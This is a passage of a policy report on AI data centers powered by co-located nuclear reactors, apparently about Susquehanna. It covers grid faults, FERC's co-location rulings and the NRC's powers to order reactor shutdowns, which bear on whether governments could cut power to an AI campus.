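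A total loss can also occur if one reactor trips while the other is shut down for refueling. If each reactor refuels every two years, one of them is out for about five weeks in an average year. If each reactor also has 1.1 unplanned stops a year, the other would trip during such an outage roughly once every nine years. This estimate is rough because it uses the rate for pressurized-water reactors and treats the events as independent. It suggests that a second reactor makes a total loss uncommon but still possible.

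**The grid is lost.** Each 1,260-megawatt unit loses 88 percent of its demand if it has 150 megawatts of load behind it, and 62 percent if it has 480. Both figures exceed the 50 percent in the Westinghouse example, and Susquehanna's boiling-water reactors probably tolerate less than that. Both units would almost certainly trip, and the campus would switch to backup power. Millions of other customers would lose up to 2,220 megawatts of supply at the same time, a very large harm to cause in order to stop one data center.

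The one possible exception is a single unit supplying all 960 megawatts to the campus. Losing the grid would remove demand for only 300 megawatts, or 24 percent of the unit's output, so the reactor might stay on. EPRI mentions research suggesting that a large behind-the-meter load could help a plant survive the loss of the grid in this way. But the time limits on offsite power would still apply, so the campus would gain a day or two at most.

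### What an owner has to study before connecting a campus

A plant owner can't just run a cable to a customer. Klein (2025), in *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads*, a presentation on EPRI's research, lists the analyses that a new connection affects:

- A stability analysis checks whether the generator stays in step with the grid after a fault.
- A short-circuit analysis works out how much current would flow in a fault, and whether the breakers can interrupt it.
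- A harmonic analysis looks at the distortion that a data center's power electronics can add to the current.
- A study of protective devices checks that the breaker nearest a fault opens first, so that a problem at the data center doesn't disconnect the reactor.
- A load rejection study covers the sudden loss of the campus, for plants with one generator and with several.
- An offsite power study checks that the new load wouldn't weaken the supply to the plant's safety equipment.

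The owner then has to decide whether the change needs the NRC's approval. Under the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.59, an owner can modify a plant without asking first if the change stays within the safety analysis the NRC has already accepted. The owner evaluates the change, keeps a record of the evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors can check the reasoning afterwards.

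A change needs a license amendment if it alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of an analyzed accident, the likelihood of a safety equipment malfunction, and the radiation consequences of either. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes that would cause a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material to be exceeded or altered, and changes that depart from the calculation methods in the plant's safety analysis.

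For a data center, the frequency criterion is probably the hardest to judge. Connecting a campus could make load rejection more common, though it wouldn't introduce a new kind of event, because every plant's safety analysis already covers load rejection. The owner has an easy case if the campus is expected to disconnect once in ten years, but a harder one if it might do so several times a year, particularly if the load is large enough to disturb the reactor each time. Judging this requires data about how the campus will behave, and for a new AI campus there may not be any.

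This test also affects who could later object to the connection. If the owner concludes that no approval is needed, the NRC never approves the data center's line itself, so it has no specific permission to withdraw. Its authority over the reactor does not change.

### Faults that travel between the plant and the data center

Data centers disconnect from the grid more readily than most users because their equipment tolerates only small changes in voltage. A lightning strike on a distant line can cause a large enough dip to matter. Epiney and colleagues explain that grid protection clears most faults in 20 to 100 milliseconds, after which many uninterruptible power supply (UPS) systems return the load to the grid within seconds. Others take longer, and staff often have to manually reconnect those that use a flywheel and a diesel engine. Some sites count disturbances and switch to backup power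 after, for example, three dips in a minute, then stay on it until someone switches them back.

In 2024, more than 1,260 megawatts of load stayed off the eastern US grid after a disturbance, even though the utilities' protection had worked correctly. One Susquehanna unit produces that much. ESIG, a non-profit association of power system engineers, warns that an AI training cluster can instantly cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts, which can affect the grid as much as losing a large generator.

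At a co-located site, the large machine nearest the data center is the reactor's own turbine. Marchetti and Groth (2026), in *A Conceptual Risk Assessment Framework for Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that existing safety analyses model what can fail inside the plant but don't usually include a customer whose behavior can disturb it. They propose adding the data center to the analysis and tracing how a broken component or cyberattack there could cause a load rejection or voltage disturbance at the plant, and how that affects the chance of core damage. An analyst could compare the result with the risk for the same reactor without the data center.

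Their paper describes the method but includes no calculations, so it doesn't show whether the added risk is large or trivial. In *Navigating Integration*, another Idaho National Laboratory report, Talbot, Bryan and colleagues (2025) say co-location could improve safety, but they list its effect on safety as an open question. They also say that nuclear plants' limited ability to change power quickly is a problem when the load varies.

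Only one set of results points to a benefit, and it comes from a simulation of a smaller system. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models a data center of up to 60 megawatts on a standard test grid and applies random faults, first with the data center alone and then with a small reactor and a battery beside it. Voltage and frequency were more stable with the reactor and battery. Because the simulation added both together, the battery may account for much of the improvement, and results for a 60-megawatt load are weak evidence for a campus sixteen times that size.

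Deliberately disconnecting a campus affects the plant in much the same way as the campus disconnecting itself, which the plant's owner should already have analyzed. A cut would be safest if the campus first reduced its demand in stages. That requires the cooperation of the data center's operator, which might not be available in the emergency the cut was meant for.

### Refueling stops and the second supply

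US reactors usually stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months. Epiney and colleagues report that these outages last about 37.5 days on average across the industry, while Constellation averaged 21.5 days across its plants in 2025. In its coverage of a paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade group, Utility Dive reports that the author cites steady output between refuelings as an advantage of co-location.

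A campus that must run continuously therefore can't rely on one reactor. The highest data center standards allow less than 1.6 hours of downtime a year at Tier III and less than half an hour at Tier IV. A 37.5-day outage lasts 900 hours, and Constellation's shorter average is more than 500 hours.

The second supply doesn't have to be the grid. It could be another reactor, a gas plant, or a set of small reactors that take turns to refuel. These alternatives cost more, according to the model that Epiney and colleagues used to choose reactor sizes for a 1,000-megawatt data center:

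| Arrangement | Reactors the model selects | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data center has grid backup | One of 1,000 MW | $87 |
| Plant can sell to the grid, data center has no grid feed | Three of 500 MW | $95 |
| No grid connection at all | Twenty-one of 50 MW | $103 |

The costs are uncertain and leave out batteries and power lines, but they show why a developer would want a grid feed if it can get one. EPRI similarly concludes that a simple connection to a single reactor is not the best choice for a data center.

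Some campuses may not need a second supply to cover the reactor's five-week outage. A company serving millions of users can't close for that long, but a campus that only trains models could, in principle, schedule its work around the outage. That would leave very expensive chips idle, and most owners would probably pay for a second supply to avoid it. Still, a developer in a hurry might accept one reactor and a planned stop. That campus would be much easier to cut off than one with two supplies, since disconnecting a single line would leave it with only its backup equipment.

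A campus is also easier to cut off during a planned outage. While one of two reactors is refueling, the campus may depend entirely on the other. The plant's owner knows the approximate dates well in advance, but a government facing an emergency usually couldn't wait for the next outage.

### Fuel already in the core

A gas-fired plant stops soon after someone closes its pipeline, but a reactor already holds its fuel and needs no daily delivery. EPRI says that nuclear plants typically have 18 to 24 months of fuel on site, and counts this as protection against severe weather and supply problems. That fuel would protect a plant equally well against an attempt to stop it by cutting off its supply.

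A reactor has the full 18 to 24 months of fuel only right after refueling. At a random moment it has 9 to 12 months left on average, and a plant close to a refueling outage may have only weeks. Operators can stretch a cycle a little by letting power decline gradually. New fuel arrives before the outage starts, so a blockade would have to begin before that delivery. Blocking fuel could keep a reactor from starting its next cycle, which might matter for a lasting agreement to halt AI development, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

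The plant depends on one outside supply that can stop in an instant, the offsite power from the grid. Cutting it would generally trip the reactor, but it would also remove a layer of protection from the cooling system. A manual trip stops the reactor just as fast and leaves that protection in place, so there is no good reason to shut the reactor down by cutting the grid connection.

The data center campus may depend on deliveries even though the reactor doesn't. Once it loses its nuclear supply, a campus with diesel generators needs regular fuel deliveries by truck within hours or days. Stopping those trucks on a public road would be easier than reaching anything inside a nuclear plant.

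## The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rejection of the Susquehanna expansion and the rules that followed

When a reactor stops, the data center beside it may go dark, switch to the plant's other reactor or start drawing on the grid. Which of these happens depends on the wiring and on what the companies' contract permits. In the United States, FERC must approve that contract. Its November 2024 decision on Susquehanna stopped the campus from growing but didn't disconnect any of it, because FERC regulates how plants connect to the grid, not what their customers do with the power.

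### What FERC has power over

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), which FERC filed in the court case over Susquehanna, traces the agency's authority over power plant connections to this law. States regulate retail sales to the final user, such as a data center.

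FERC works through two main procedures. Under section 205 of the Act, a company files the terms it wants and must show that they are just and reasonable. Under section 206, FERC can examine terms already in force and replace them if it finds them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC rejected the Susquehanna expansion in a section 205 case. Three months later it opened the section 206 case that produced the general rules on co-location.

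Since 2003, FERC has required grid operators to use a standard interconnection agreement, partly to stop utilities from favoring their own power plants. An operator that wants different terms for one plant must file them and show that each is necessary because of "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors". Showing that the terms are as good as the standard ones, or better, isn't enough.

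### How the campus got its 300 megawatts

Susquehanna's first agreement with PJM and PPL dates from 2015. In its November 2024 order, FERC traces the data center plan to April 2021, when PJM filed an agreement to study the effect of connecting large data centers behind the plant's meter. The three companies set the 300-megawatt limit in an amended interconnection service agreement in February 2023.

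Nobody objected to the amendment, so the commissioners never voted on it. FERC staff accepted it by letter in March 2023 under delegated authority. In May 2024, staff accepted another uncontested amendment, which cut one unit's capacity interconnection rights by 148 megawatts to account for the campus.

The 2023 agreement required Susquehanna to install equipment to prevent power from flowing from PPL's lines to the campus, backing up the requirement that the campus separate when the plant stopped generating. The arrangement failed in November 2023, eight months after staff accepted it, when one of the reactors had an unplanned outage and the campus drew power from the grid for several hours. Susquehanna told FERC that this was inadvertent and that the other reactor should have taken over. It paid PPL for the service, changed the configuration and added protective equipment. Under the new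 design, a loss of generation sends duplicate signals to an isolation breaker, which cuts the campus off from the grid.

This outage is the only real-world test of the separation that appears in the case, and the data center stayed on. If an official had tripped that reactor to stop the computing, the campus would have kept running on power from other plants, in breach of its contract. The added breaker signals make a repeat less likely, though only another outage or a deliberate test would show how well they work.

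### The terms PJM proposed for 480 megawatts

PJM based its June 2024 request for 480 megawatts on studies that found the campus could take that much without materially affecting the transmission system. Taking more would leave the grid unable to deliver the region's generation reliably, so the planned 960 megawatts would have to wait for upgrades.

PJM also proposed much more detailed rules for operating the site:

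- Protective equipment would still have to separate the campus if the plant's generation stopped.

- Besides the ban on automatic switching to the other reactor and the need for PJM's authorization, Susquehanna in some conditions had to buy replacement capacity before it switched, because the region was counting on the second reactor.
- The campus was "not Network Load", meaning that nobody had arranged ordinary grid service for it. Any draw from the grid would be a breach.
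- Susquehanna had to give PJM and PPL data about shutdowns and automatic trips when they asked for it.
- Susquehanna had to cure any breach, even one caused by whoever owned or operated the campus.

The authorization requirement would have let PJM veto the campus's backup supply, but only while a reactor was out of service. If one reactor tripped during a heat wave, PJM could have refused to let the other supply the affected part of the campus, which would then have had to rely on its own generators.

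PPL supported the amendment because it considered the existing agreement unsafe for the grid. PPL's engineers couldn't see the campus's load while the plant was supplying it. PPL warned that if a unit tripped, that load could appear on its system without notice and draw power backward through the stopped plant's equipment. It said a rejection would leave it and PJM in an "untenable position".

### The $140 million argument

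Exelon and American Electric Power, the utilities that opposed the amendment, argued that the campus would depend on the grid without paying for it. They said that anyone who buys directly from a nuclear plant depends on the grid because the plant does. The campus's demand would also vary while the reactors ran at steady output, so other power stations would have to make up the difference. PJM's independent market monitor added that if every nuclear plant in the region made a similar deal, energy and capacity prices would rise for everyone else.

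The two utilities' consultants estimated that the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year onto other customers. They assumed a 480-megawatt load running at 98 percent of its maximum and applied PPL's retail rate for large users, including transmission, distribution, some PJM services and taxes. That load would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the estimate equals roughly $34 per megawatt-hour.

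Talen's subsidiary Susquehanna Nuclear replied that the estimate was only the amount PPL would have earned if the campus had been its customer. PPL had built nothing to serve the campus, so it had no such costs to pass on to anyone else. PPL also thought the estimate was too high. Constellation, which wanted to make similar deals at its own plants, argued that a fully isolated data center uses no grid services. It said that if anyone used them, the generator did, and FERC had decided years earlier not to charge generators.

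The two sides compared the campus with different alternatives. A co-located campus takes nothing from PPL's existing revenue if the alternative is no campus at all, but it removes a large contribution to the cost of shared lines if the alternative is the same campus on the grid. The $140 million is best read as an upper limit on that loss, since it doesn't subtract what PPL would have spent to serve such a big customer.

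Constellation's claim of full isolation is harder to accept. PJM, which was asking FERC to approve the deal, told Maryland regulators in September 2024 that co-located load is synchronized to PJM's system "under any configuration" and benefits from that system.

### The vote of November 1, 2024

Only three of FERC's five commissioners took part. Mark Christie and Lindsay See voted to reject the amendment, and Willie Phillips, then the chairman, voted to accept it.

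The majority did not rule on the cost argument, and said that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved". It rejected the amendment on the narrower ground that terms PJM might offer to everyone were not necessary for any interest unique to Susquehanna. PJM claimed to have written the terms for Susquehanna's particular circumstances, but in April 2024, two months before the filing, it had published general guidance on co-located load with many of the same provisions, including the rules on using a second unit as backup and on getting PJM's approval first. The record also showed that other companies wanted similar arrangements.

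PJM and Phillips had stressed that the project was the first of its kind. The majority answered that being first doesn't by itself create the reliability concerns or legal issues that the test requires.

Christie wrote separately to say that he had an open mind about co-location and that PJM could try again. He worried that if FERC approved the deal, other companies would use it as a precedent for their own before anyone had worked out the consequences for reliability and consumers' bills. FERC had held a day-long conference on those consequences the same day.

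Phillips called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He argued that national security depends on U.S. leadership in AI, which requires data centers with reliable electricity. He would have approved the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on how the site operated, including its use of backup power. PJM could have written general rules in the meantime. Christie responded that the danger to national security was "simply unproven on this record".

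The majority's reading of the test seems stronger, since PJM never explained why general guidance had become a special need at one plant. But Phillips was right that the result was awkward, because the rejected amendment had stricter rules for separating the campus than the agreement it would have replaced. FERC left the campus under that older agreement, which had been in force during the November 2023 outage, with only the improvements Susquehanna had made since then.

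### The refusal to reconsider, and the appeal

PJM did not pursue the amendment, but Susquehanna asked FERC to reconsider. FERC refused on April 10, 2025, again by 2–1. It clarified that other companies could still file special agreements for co-located data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Phillips dissented again, writing in FERC's *Docket No. ER24-2172-002* that he hoped the general case FERC had by then opened would remove what he saw as unnecessary roadblocks.

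Susquehanna had already taken the case to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in January 2025. Exelon, American Electric Power, PPL and Vistra joined it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement*. Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025) reports that Susquehanna mainly argued that FERC had misapplied its own test. They disagreed over whether special terms have to be both unique and necessary, as FERC maintains, or only necessary.

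FERC's lawyers responded in October 2025 by asking the court to dismiss the appeal, or at least to wait until Amazon's supply had moved to the grid and then dismiss it. They argued that a ruling on the private connection would soon affect nobody, because Talen had agreed in June to supply Amazon through the grid instead.

FERC's website lists the case without a decision, but the page was last updated in October 2025 (FERC, 2025), and the outcome remains unclear in late 2026. If crews finished the rewiring planned for the spring, the judges would have good reason to dismiss the case without ruling on whether the rejection was lawful.

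### What FERC could do to a data center already running

The 300 megawatts stayed connected because nobody had asked FERC to disconnect them. In a section 205 case, FERC rules on the change a company proposes, and if FERC rejects it, the old terms continue.

FERC could have opened a section 206 case against the existing terms. If it had built a record and found the terms unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, it could in theory have lowered the limit, added conditions or required the campus to pay for grid service. This process is too slow for an emergency. In the general PJM case, which began in February 2025, building the record and reaching a finding took ten months, and FERC was still settling details in June 2026.

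The agreement also lets PJM and PPL act if the campus draws power from the grid without permission. Susquehanna would then be in breach, and they could use the contract's breach process or refer the matter to FERC. The agreement gives them no basis for acting against a campus that stays within its limit and uses only the reactor's power, whatever its computers are doing.

These measures apply to the parties to the interconnection service agreement, and Amazon is not a party to it. Constellation and Vistra argued in 2024 that FERC had no jurisdiction over the private sale to the campus, because the electricity neither came from the interstate grid nor entered it. FERC rejected the amendment without settling that question. When it wrote general rules for PJM in December 2025, FERC also declined to decide who has jurisdiction over connecting retail customers under a co-location arrangement.

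FERC could act only for reasons that concern electricity. Susquehanna told the Fifth Circuit that data centers help national security and American competitiveness, and FERC's lawyers replied that these issues were beyond the scope of the case. A government lawyer who argued in an interconnection case that an AI campus threatened national security would probably get the same reply. The FERC majority wrote in 2024 that national security is part of the agency's mission, but it declined to let a general security claim override the interconnection test. Emergency powers over the electricity supply come from separate legal authority, held mainly by the Department of Energy.

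FERC most clearly influences the size of an AI campus, through limits such as the 300-megawatt cap at Susquehanna. These limits affect a company before it builds, while it can still change its plans.

### The December 2025 order for PJM

In February 2025, FERC ordered PJM either to defend its lack of general rules on co-location or to explain what changes were needed. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff, the rulebook of prices and conditions that FERC approves, unjust and unreasonable. It found that the tariff did not set clear or consistent terms for plants that serve co-located load or for the customers that arrange transmission for that load.

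The new rules treat a co-located campus as a user of the grid. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* explains that the plant owner has to identify an eligible customer, a party entitled to buy transmission service, that will take service for the campus. That customer has four options:

- **Network service** is the ordinary full service. PJM bills for the campus's whole demand, including the part the plant next door supplies.
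- **Interim service** is for customers waiting for the grid upgrades that full service requires. They can draw power when the grid has some to spare.
- **Firm contract demand** reserves a fixed amount of grid power. PJM plans for that amount and no more.
- **Non-firm contract demand** also sets an amount, but PJM can interrupt it.

Interim customers pay the network rate but no charge for generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. In return, they agree to cut their load before the grid reaches emergency conditions.

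FERC illustrated firm contract demand with a 1,000-megawatt load next to 900 megawatts of generation. The customer buys firm service for the 100 megawatts that the generation doesn't cover. With network service, it would pay for all 1,000 megawatts.

If the generation stopped while the campus kept running at full power, the campus's draw on the grid would jump from 100 to 1,000 megawatts within moments. PJM would have neither planned for the additional 900 megawatts nor bought capacity to cover them. Protective equipment therefore has to detect the loss and take 900 megawatts of load off the grid, by shutting it down or moving it to on-site backup. If the generation falls only to 600 megawatts, the equipment has to remove 300.

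For the grid, this is like the separation required at Susquehanna, except that the campus keeps its 100 megawatts. That matters to someone trying to stop the computing, because 100 megawatts would run around 50,000 AI chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. That's enough to train a large model, although more slowly than the full campus could.

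The table applies the four options to the same campus when all 900 megawatts of generation stop. It assumes that both contract demand services cover 100 megawatts, and it leaves out batteries and on-site generators.

| Service | Grid power available to the campus | Load that must come off the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | 1,000 MW | None |
| Interim service | Up to 1,000 MW, if the grid can spare it | None, unless PJM calls for a cut |
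| Firm contract demand | 100 MW | 900 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to 100 MW, if the grid can spare it | 900 MW, or all 1,000 if PJM interrupts the service |

A reactor shutdown would not affect a campus with full network service, but it could stop almost all of a campus with a small contract demand. The customer will choose between the two, mainly on cost and speed. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* describes firm contract demand as a service for loads that can keep within a limit by using on-site generation. A company that can't tolerate interruptions would probably pay for full service.

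Interim and non-firm customers have also agreed in advance to let PJM interrupt their grid supply, which is the closest these rules come to a power to shut a data center down. But PJM would use this power when electricity was short, and it applies only to electricity from the grid. In FERC's example, if PJM cut the grid supply while the reactor was running, the campus would still have 900 of its 1,000 megawatts.

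Under an extra restriction, owners of existing power plants can't take capacity away from the grid to serve a co-located customer until the upgrades they have to pay for are in service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Supplying a data center through a private line from an operating reactor may therefore take longer than developers once expected.

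PJM's older rules let some customers lower their charges by subtracting on-site generation from their demand. FERC also found that these rules were no longer just and reasonable, and told PJM to revise them and set up a transition for customers already using them.

### The orders of 2026

PJM then had to write these instructions into its tariff. FERC issued a first compliance order in April 2026 and a much longer one on June 18, the *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), which runs to more than 250 pages. By then, See was the only commissioner still in office of the three who had voted on Susquehanna.

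FERC accepted some of PJM's proposed language and rejected the rest. It also changed parts of its December order in response to requests for rehearing, and set rates and terms for the three new services. Its rulings covered protective equipment, communications and alarms, penalties, and the procedures for curtailing interim and non-firm customers. It gave PJM and the region's transmission owners 60 days, until mid-August, to file revised language.

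The penalties matter because a campus can exceed its limit even when all its equipment is working. A company running a valuable training job might rather pay a charge than stop. An automatic breaker removes that choice, provided the company hasn't disabled it.

In June, FERC also ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, to defend their rules for connecting large loads or explain how they would change them. These were show-cause orders, the same kind that started the PJM case. Troutman Energy Report describes them as FERC's first response to an October 2025 letter in which the energy secretary directed it to consider national rules on connecting large loads to the transmission system. That proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of public comments.

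Some regions had already started writing their own rules. In January 2026, FERC approved special procedures for large loads at Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for a group of central states, and it approved a further service there in June.

The energy secretary's proposal could extend FERC's authority further than the Susquehanna case did. National rules on large loads would cover the data center's connection to the transmission system as well as the power plant's. FERC could then require every new campus to meet certain conditions before receiving power, such as installing equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect it remotely. States could challenge such rules as intruding on their authority over retail customers. The main Texas grid, where developers are planning many large campuses, would remain mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

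## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor

The NRC can order an owner to shut down a reactor, make the order effective immediately, and keep it in force while the owner contests it. FERC can limit how large a co-located campus grows, but it cannot decide whether the reactor runs. The NRC has rarely ordered a shutdown. When US reactors have stopped for regulatory reasons, it was usually because a limit in the plant's license required it or because the owner agreed to stop before the NRC issued an order.

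### The powers in the Atomic Energy Act

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a license from the NRC, which sets the license's conditions. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, sets out the relevant parts of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 161 lets the agency issue orders to protect public health and safety or to support the common defense and security. Section 186 lets it revoke a license for reasons that include a false statement to the agency, a breach of the license, or new circumstances that would have justified refusing the license. Section 189 gives affected people the right to request a hearing.

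An NRC order can modify, suspend or revoke a license. Suspension fits an emergency best because it stops the reactor but keeps the license in place, so the reactor can restart later. A modification could cap the reactor's power instead.

Section 186 also allows the NRC to take back a plant's nuclear fuel after revoking its license. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public health, the NRC may enter a plant and operate it before holding any hearing, although the government must pay compensation. The NRC has no crews to run a commercial reactor, so it would still need the plant's operators.

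### From a decision to a binding order

The procedure is in a short regulation, 10 CFR 2.202. According to eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the government's online text of the rule, an order must do five things:

- allege a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other facts that justify the action, and specify the action
- require a written answer under oath, normally within 20 days
- tell the owner, and anyone else the order may harm, how to ask for a hearing
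- specify the issues for that hearing
- state when the order takes effect

An NRC order normally takes effect only after the reactor's owner has had 30 days to request a hearing. But the rule allows the NRC to make an order effective immediately if it finds that the public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful. The NRC must give its reasons in the order.

Willfulness covers careless disregard for the rules as well as deliberate violations. The NRC's Enforcement Policy, the agency's guide to using its powers, also lists the common defense and security as a ground for making an order effective immediately. The regulation's provision on immediate effect doesn't use those words, though "public interest" may be broad enough to include them.

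The NRC can order a reactor to shut down because of a newly discovered crack or design error, even if the owner and staff followed every rule. If the order calls for new equipment or procedures, the NRC may also have to satisfy its backfit rule, under which it must justify new requirements for existing plants. A temporary order that only stops the reactor would probably not count as a backfit.

### Who can sign

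Five commissioners head the NRC and can issue an order by majority vote. They have also delegated this power to a few senior officials. *Delegation of Authority for Imminent Security Threats to NRC Licensees* (Reyes, 2005) listed three: the executive director for operations, who runs the agency day to day, and the heads of the offices responsible for reactors and for nuclear materials.

In a memo, Reyes, then the executive director, asked the commissioners to let four more executives issue orders during an imminent security threat, such as a suspicious aircraft approaching a plant. Whichever executive knew most about the threat would decide, and could give the order orally and put it in writing later. But the executive could only tell the plant to follow its existing procedures for limiting a release of radiation. The delegation now in force may differ from this request.

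Under the Enforcement Policy, staff must notify the commissioners in writing of every order. Even an official authorized to sign orders needs the commissioners' advance approval for any action that requires weighing the harm of stopping a plant against the hazard of letting it run. Shutting down a large reactor during a heat wave would almost certainly need that approval.

In an emergency, the Chairman can act without a Commission vote. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 exposed confusion about who was in charge, the government adopted Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980. It transfers all the Commission's functions to the Chairman during an emergency "concerning a particular facility or materials" that the NRC licenses or regulates. The Chairman can declare the emergency and issue orders, or delegate those tasks to another commissioner or to staff. The plan requires the Chairman to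 follow the Commission's policies, keep the other commissioners informed as far as possible, and report to them afterwards.

The NRC can issue an order fastest in an emergency, when one person can decide. But the emergency has to concern the nuclear plant, and the NRC does not license a data center next door.

### How an owner could contest the order

When a shutdown order takes effect immediately, the owner has to stop the reactor before disputing it. The owner can then demand a full hearing on whether the order was justified, and can also file a motion to set aside its immediate effect. The dispute goes to a single presiding officer or to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which usually has one lawyer and two technical members.

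| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Owner stops the reactor | Whatever the order specifies |
| Owner answers and demands a hearing | 20 days, unless the order sets another period |
| Owner files a motion to set aside immediate effect | With the answer or earlier |
| NRC staff respond to the motion | 5 days after receiving it |
| Presiding officer rules on the motion | "Expeditiously", generally within 15 days |

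An owner who challenged an order the day after receiving it might get a ruling in a little over two weeks. The presiding officer may not suspend the order in the meantime. If the owner loses, the ruling is the agency's final decision on immediate effect, and the owner can go to a federal appeals court. A ruling for the owner has no effect until the commissioners review it, so the reactor can't restart before then. A court could suspend the order sooner, but the owner would have to persuade judges to overrule the NRC on a question of nuclear safety.

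The presiding officer decides the motion based on whether "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which first proposed this procedure, compared the standard to probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for an arrest. The evidence must lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the action is necessary or the alleged violation was willful. A sworn statement from an NRC official can be enough, even if the official has no first-hand knowledge of the facts. In the same document, the NRC told presiding officers to draw inferences in its staff's favor.

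In 2005, a licensing board described the standard for keeping an order in effect before a full hearing as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence". At the hearing, the staff must show that their case is more likely true than not. An order could therefore keep a reactor shut for months on evidence that is later found too weak to uphold it.

The NRC's rule on challenging immediately effective orders once left it unclear who had the burden of proof. In the case of David Geisen, a former employee of Ohio's Davis-Besse plant whom the NRC barred from the nuclear industry in 2006, a judge pointed out that the text could be read to put the whole burden on the person contesting an order. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) settled the question. The owner must first produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded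 allegations or error. The staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect. The 2015 rule also confirmed that a presiding officer can hear live witnesses, but without subpoenas or document exchanges, which would slow the case.

A data center's owner would have fewer rights than the plant's owner to challenge a shutdown order. Only someone who received the order can file the motion against its immediate effect. The data center's owner could ask for a full hearing if the order harmed it, but it would have to show an interest that the NRC recognizes, and NRC tribunals have generally refused hearings to people whose only loss is financial. It would probably have to rely on the plant's owner to fight the order, or go to court itself.

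### Limits that stop a reactor without an order

The technical specifications in each license require operators to shut the reactor down manually in many situations, without a separate order from the NRC. The limits on running without offsite power are one example. For failures not covered elsewhere in the specifications, the standard version for Westinghouse reactors gives operators one hour to start preparing for shutdown and requires them to end the chain reaction within seven hours and reach cold shutdown within 37.

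Operators follow these limits without waiting for the NRC, and the company reports the shutdown afterwards. This is probably the most dependable way nuclear law stops a reactor, because the owner accepted the limits in advance and the crew trains to apply them. But an official can't trigger such a shutdown by declaring an emergency, because it requires a plant condition such as a failed pump or a measurement outside its permitted range.

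The NRC can also let a plant keep running for a short time after the limits would have required it to stop. It does this through a notice of enforcement discretion, for instance during severe weather when the region needs the power.

### Confirmatory action letters and voluntary shutdowns

A confirmatory action letter records what an owner has agreed to do, such as keeping a reactor off until the NRC has reviewed a repair. It isn't an order, and the NRC can issue the letter without making the findings that an order requires. Under the Enforcement Policy, the agency expects owners to keep such commitments and will consider an order if they don't.

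A letter from the NRC can have as much effect as an order. In January 2012, a steam generator tube leaked at one reactor at the San Onofre plant in California while the other was down for refueling. In March, the NRC sent a letter confirming that Southern California Edison would not restart either reactor without the agency's permission. The company never got that permission, and in June 2013 it announced it would close the plant permanently.

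Owners agree to shut down because they will need the NRC's cooperation later to renew other licenses and run other plants. A company that resists may face an order, more inspections and a slower restart. Agreement also spares the NRC a hearing where its evidence would be tested. But negotiation takes time and lets the company bargain over the shutdown date.

The NRC can also demand information under oath to decide whether an order is necessary. Members of the public can petition for enforcement action, including a shutdown, but the agency's review is too slow for most emergencies.

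### Five plants in March 1979

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors shut because of an error in a computer program. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on pipes. The program let forces with opposite signs cancel out, so the calculated stress could be too low. Pipes that cooled the reactor might therefore have been too weak to survive an earthquake.

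The owners had 48 hours to bring the plants to cold shutdown. The NRC acted because it could no longer rely on the calculations behind the safety case, although there had been no accident or earthquake and nobody had shown that any particular pipe would break. Maine Yankee restarted after roughly ten weeks, while others stayed shut until August or later.

This is the best evidence that the NRC can act quickly against several owners at once. It also drew complaints because the country was short of oil and the plants' customers had to pay for replacement power.

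### The sister plants of Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island Unit 2 partially melted down on March 28, 1979, fifteen days after that order. Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor, and seven other operating reactors shared its basic design: three at Oconee in South Carolina, and one each at Arkansas Nuclear One, Rancho Seco in California, Crystal River in Florida and Davis-Besse.

The NRC first sent these plants instructions and allowed them to operate. In late April, a month after the accident, its staff recommended shutting them down. The owners then agreed to shut the plants down, or keep them shut if they were already off, while they changed equipment and retrained operators. In May the NRC issued orders confirming these agreements. By July it had cleared all seven plants to restart.

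Three Mile Island Unit 1, now the Crane plant, was shut for refueling when the accident happened at Unit 2. The NRC ordered it to stay shut in July 1979, and hearings, appeals and repairs kept it off until October 1985. The NRC can keep a stopped reactor off much more easily than it can stop a running one, because the owner bears the burden of any delay.

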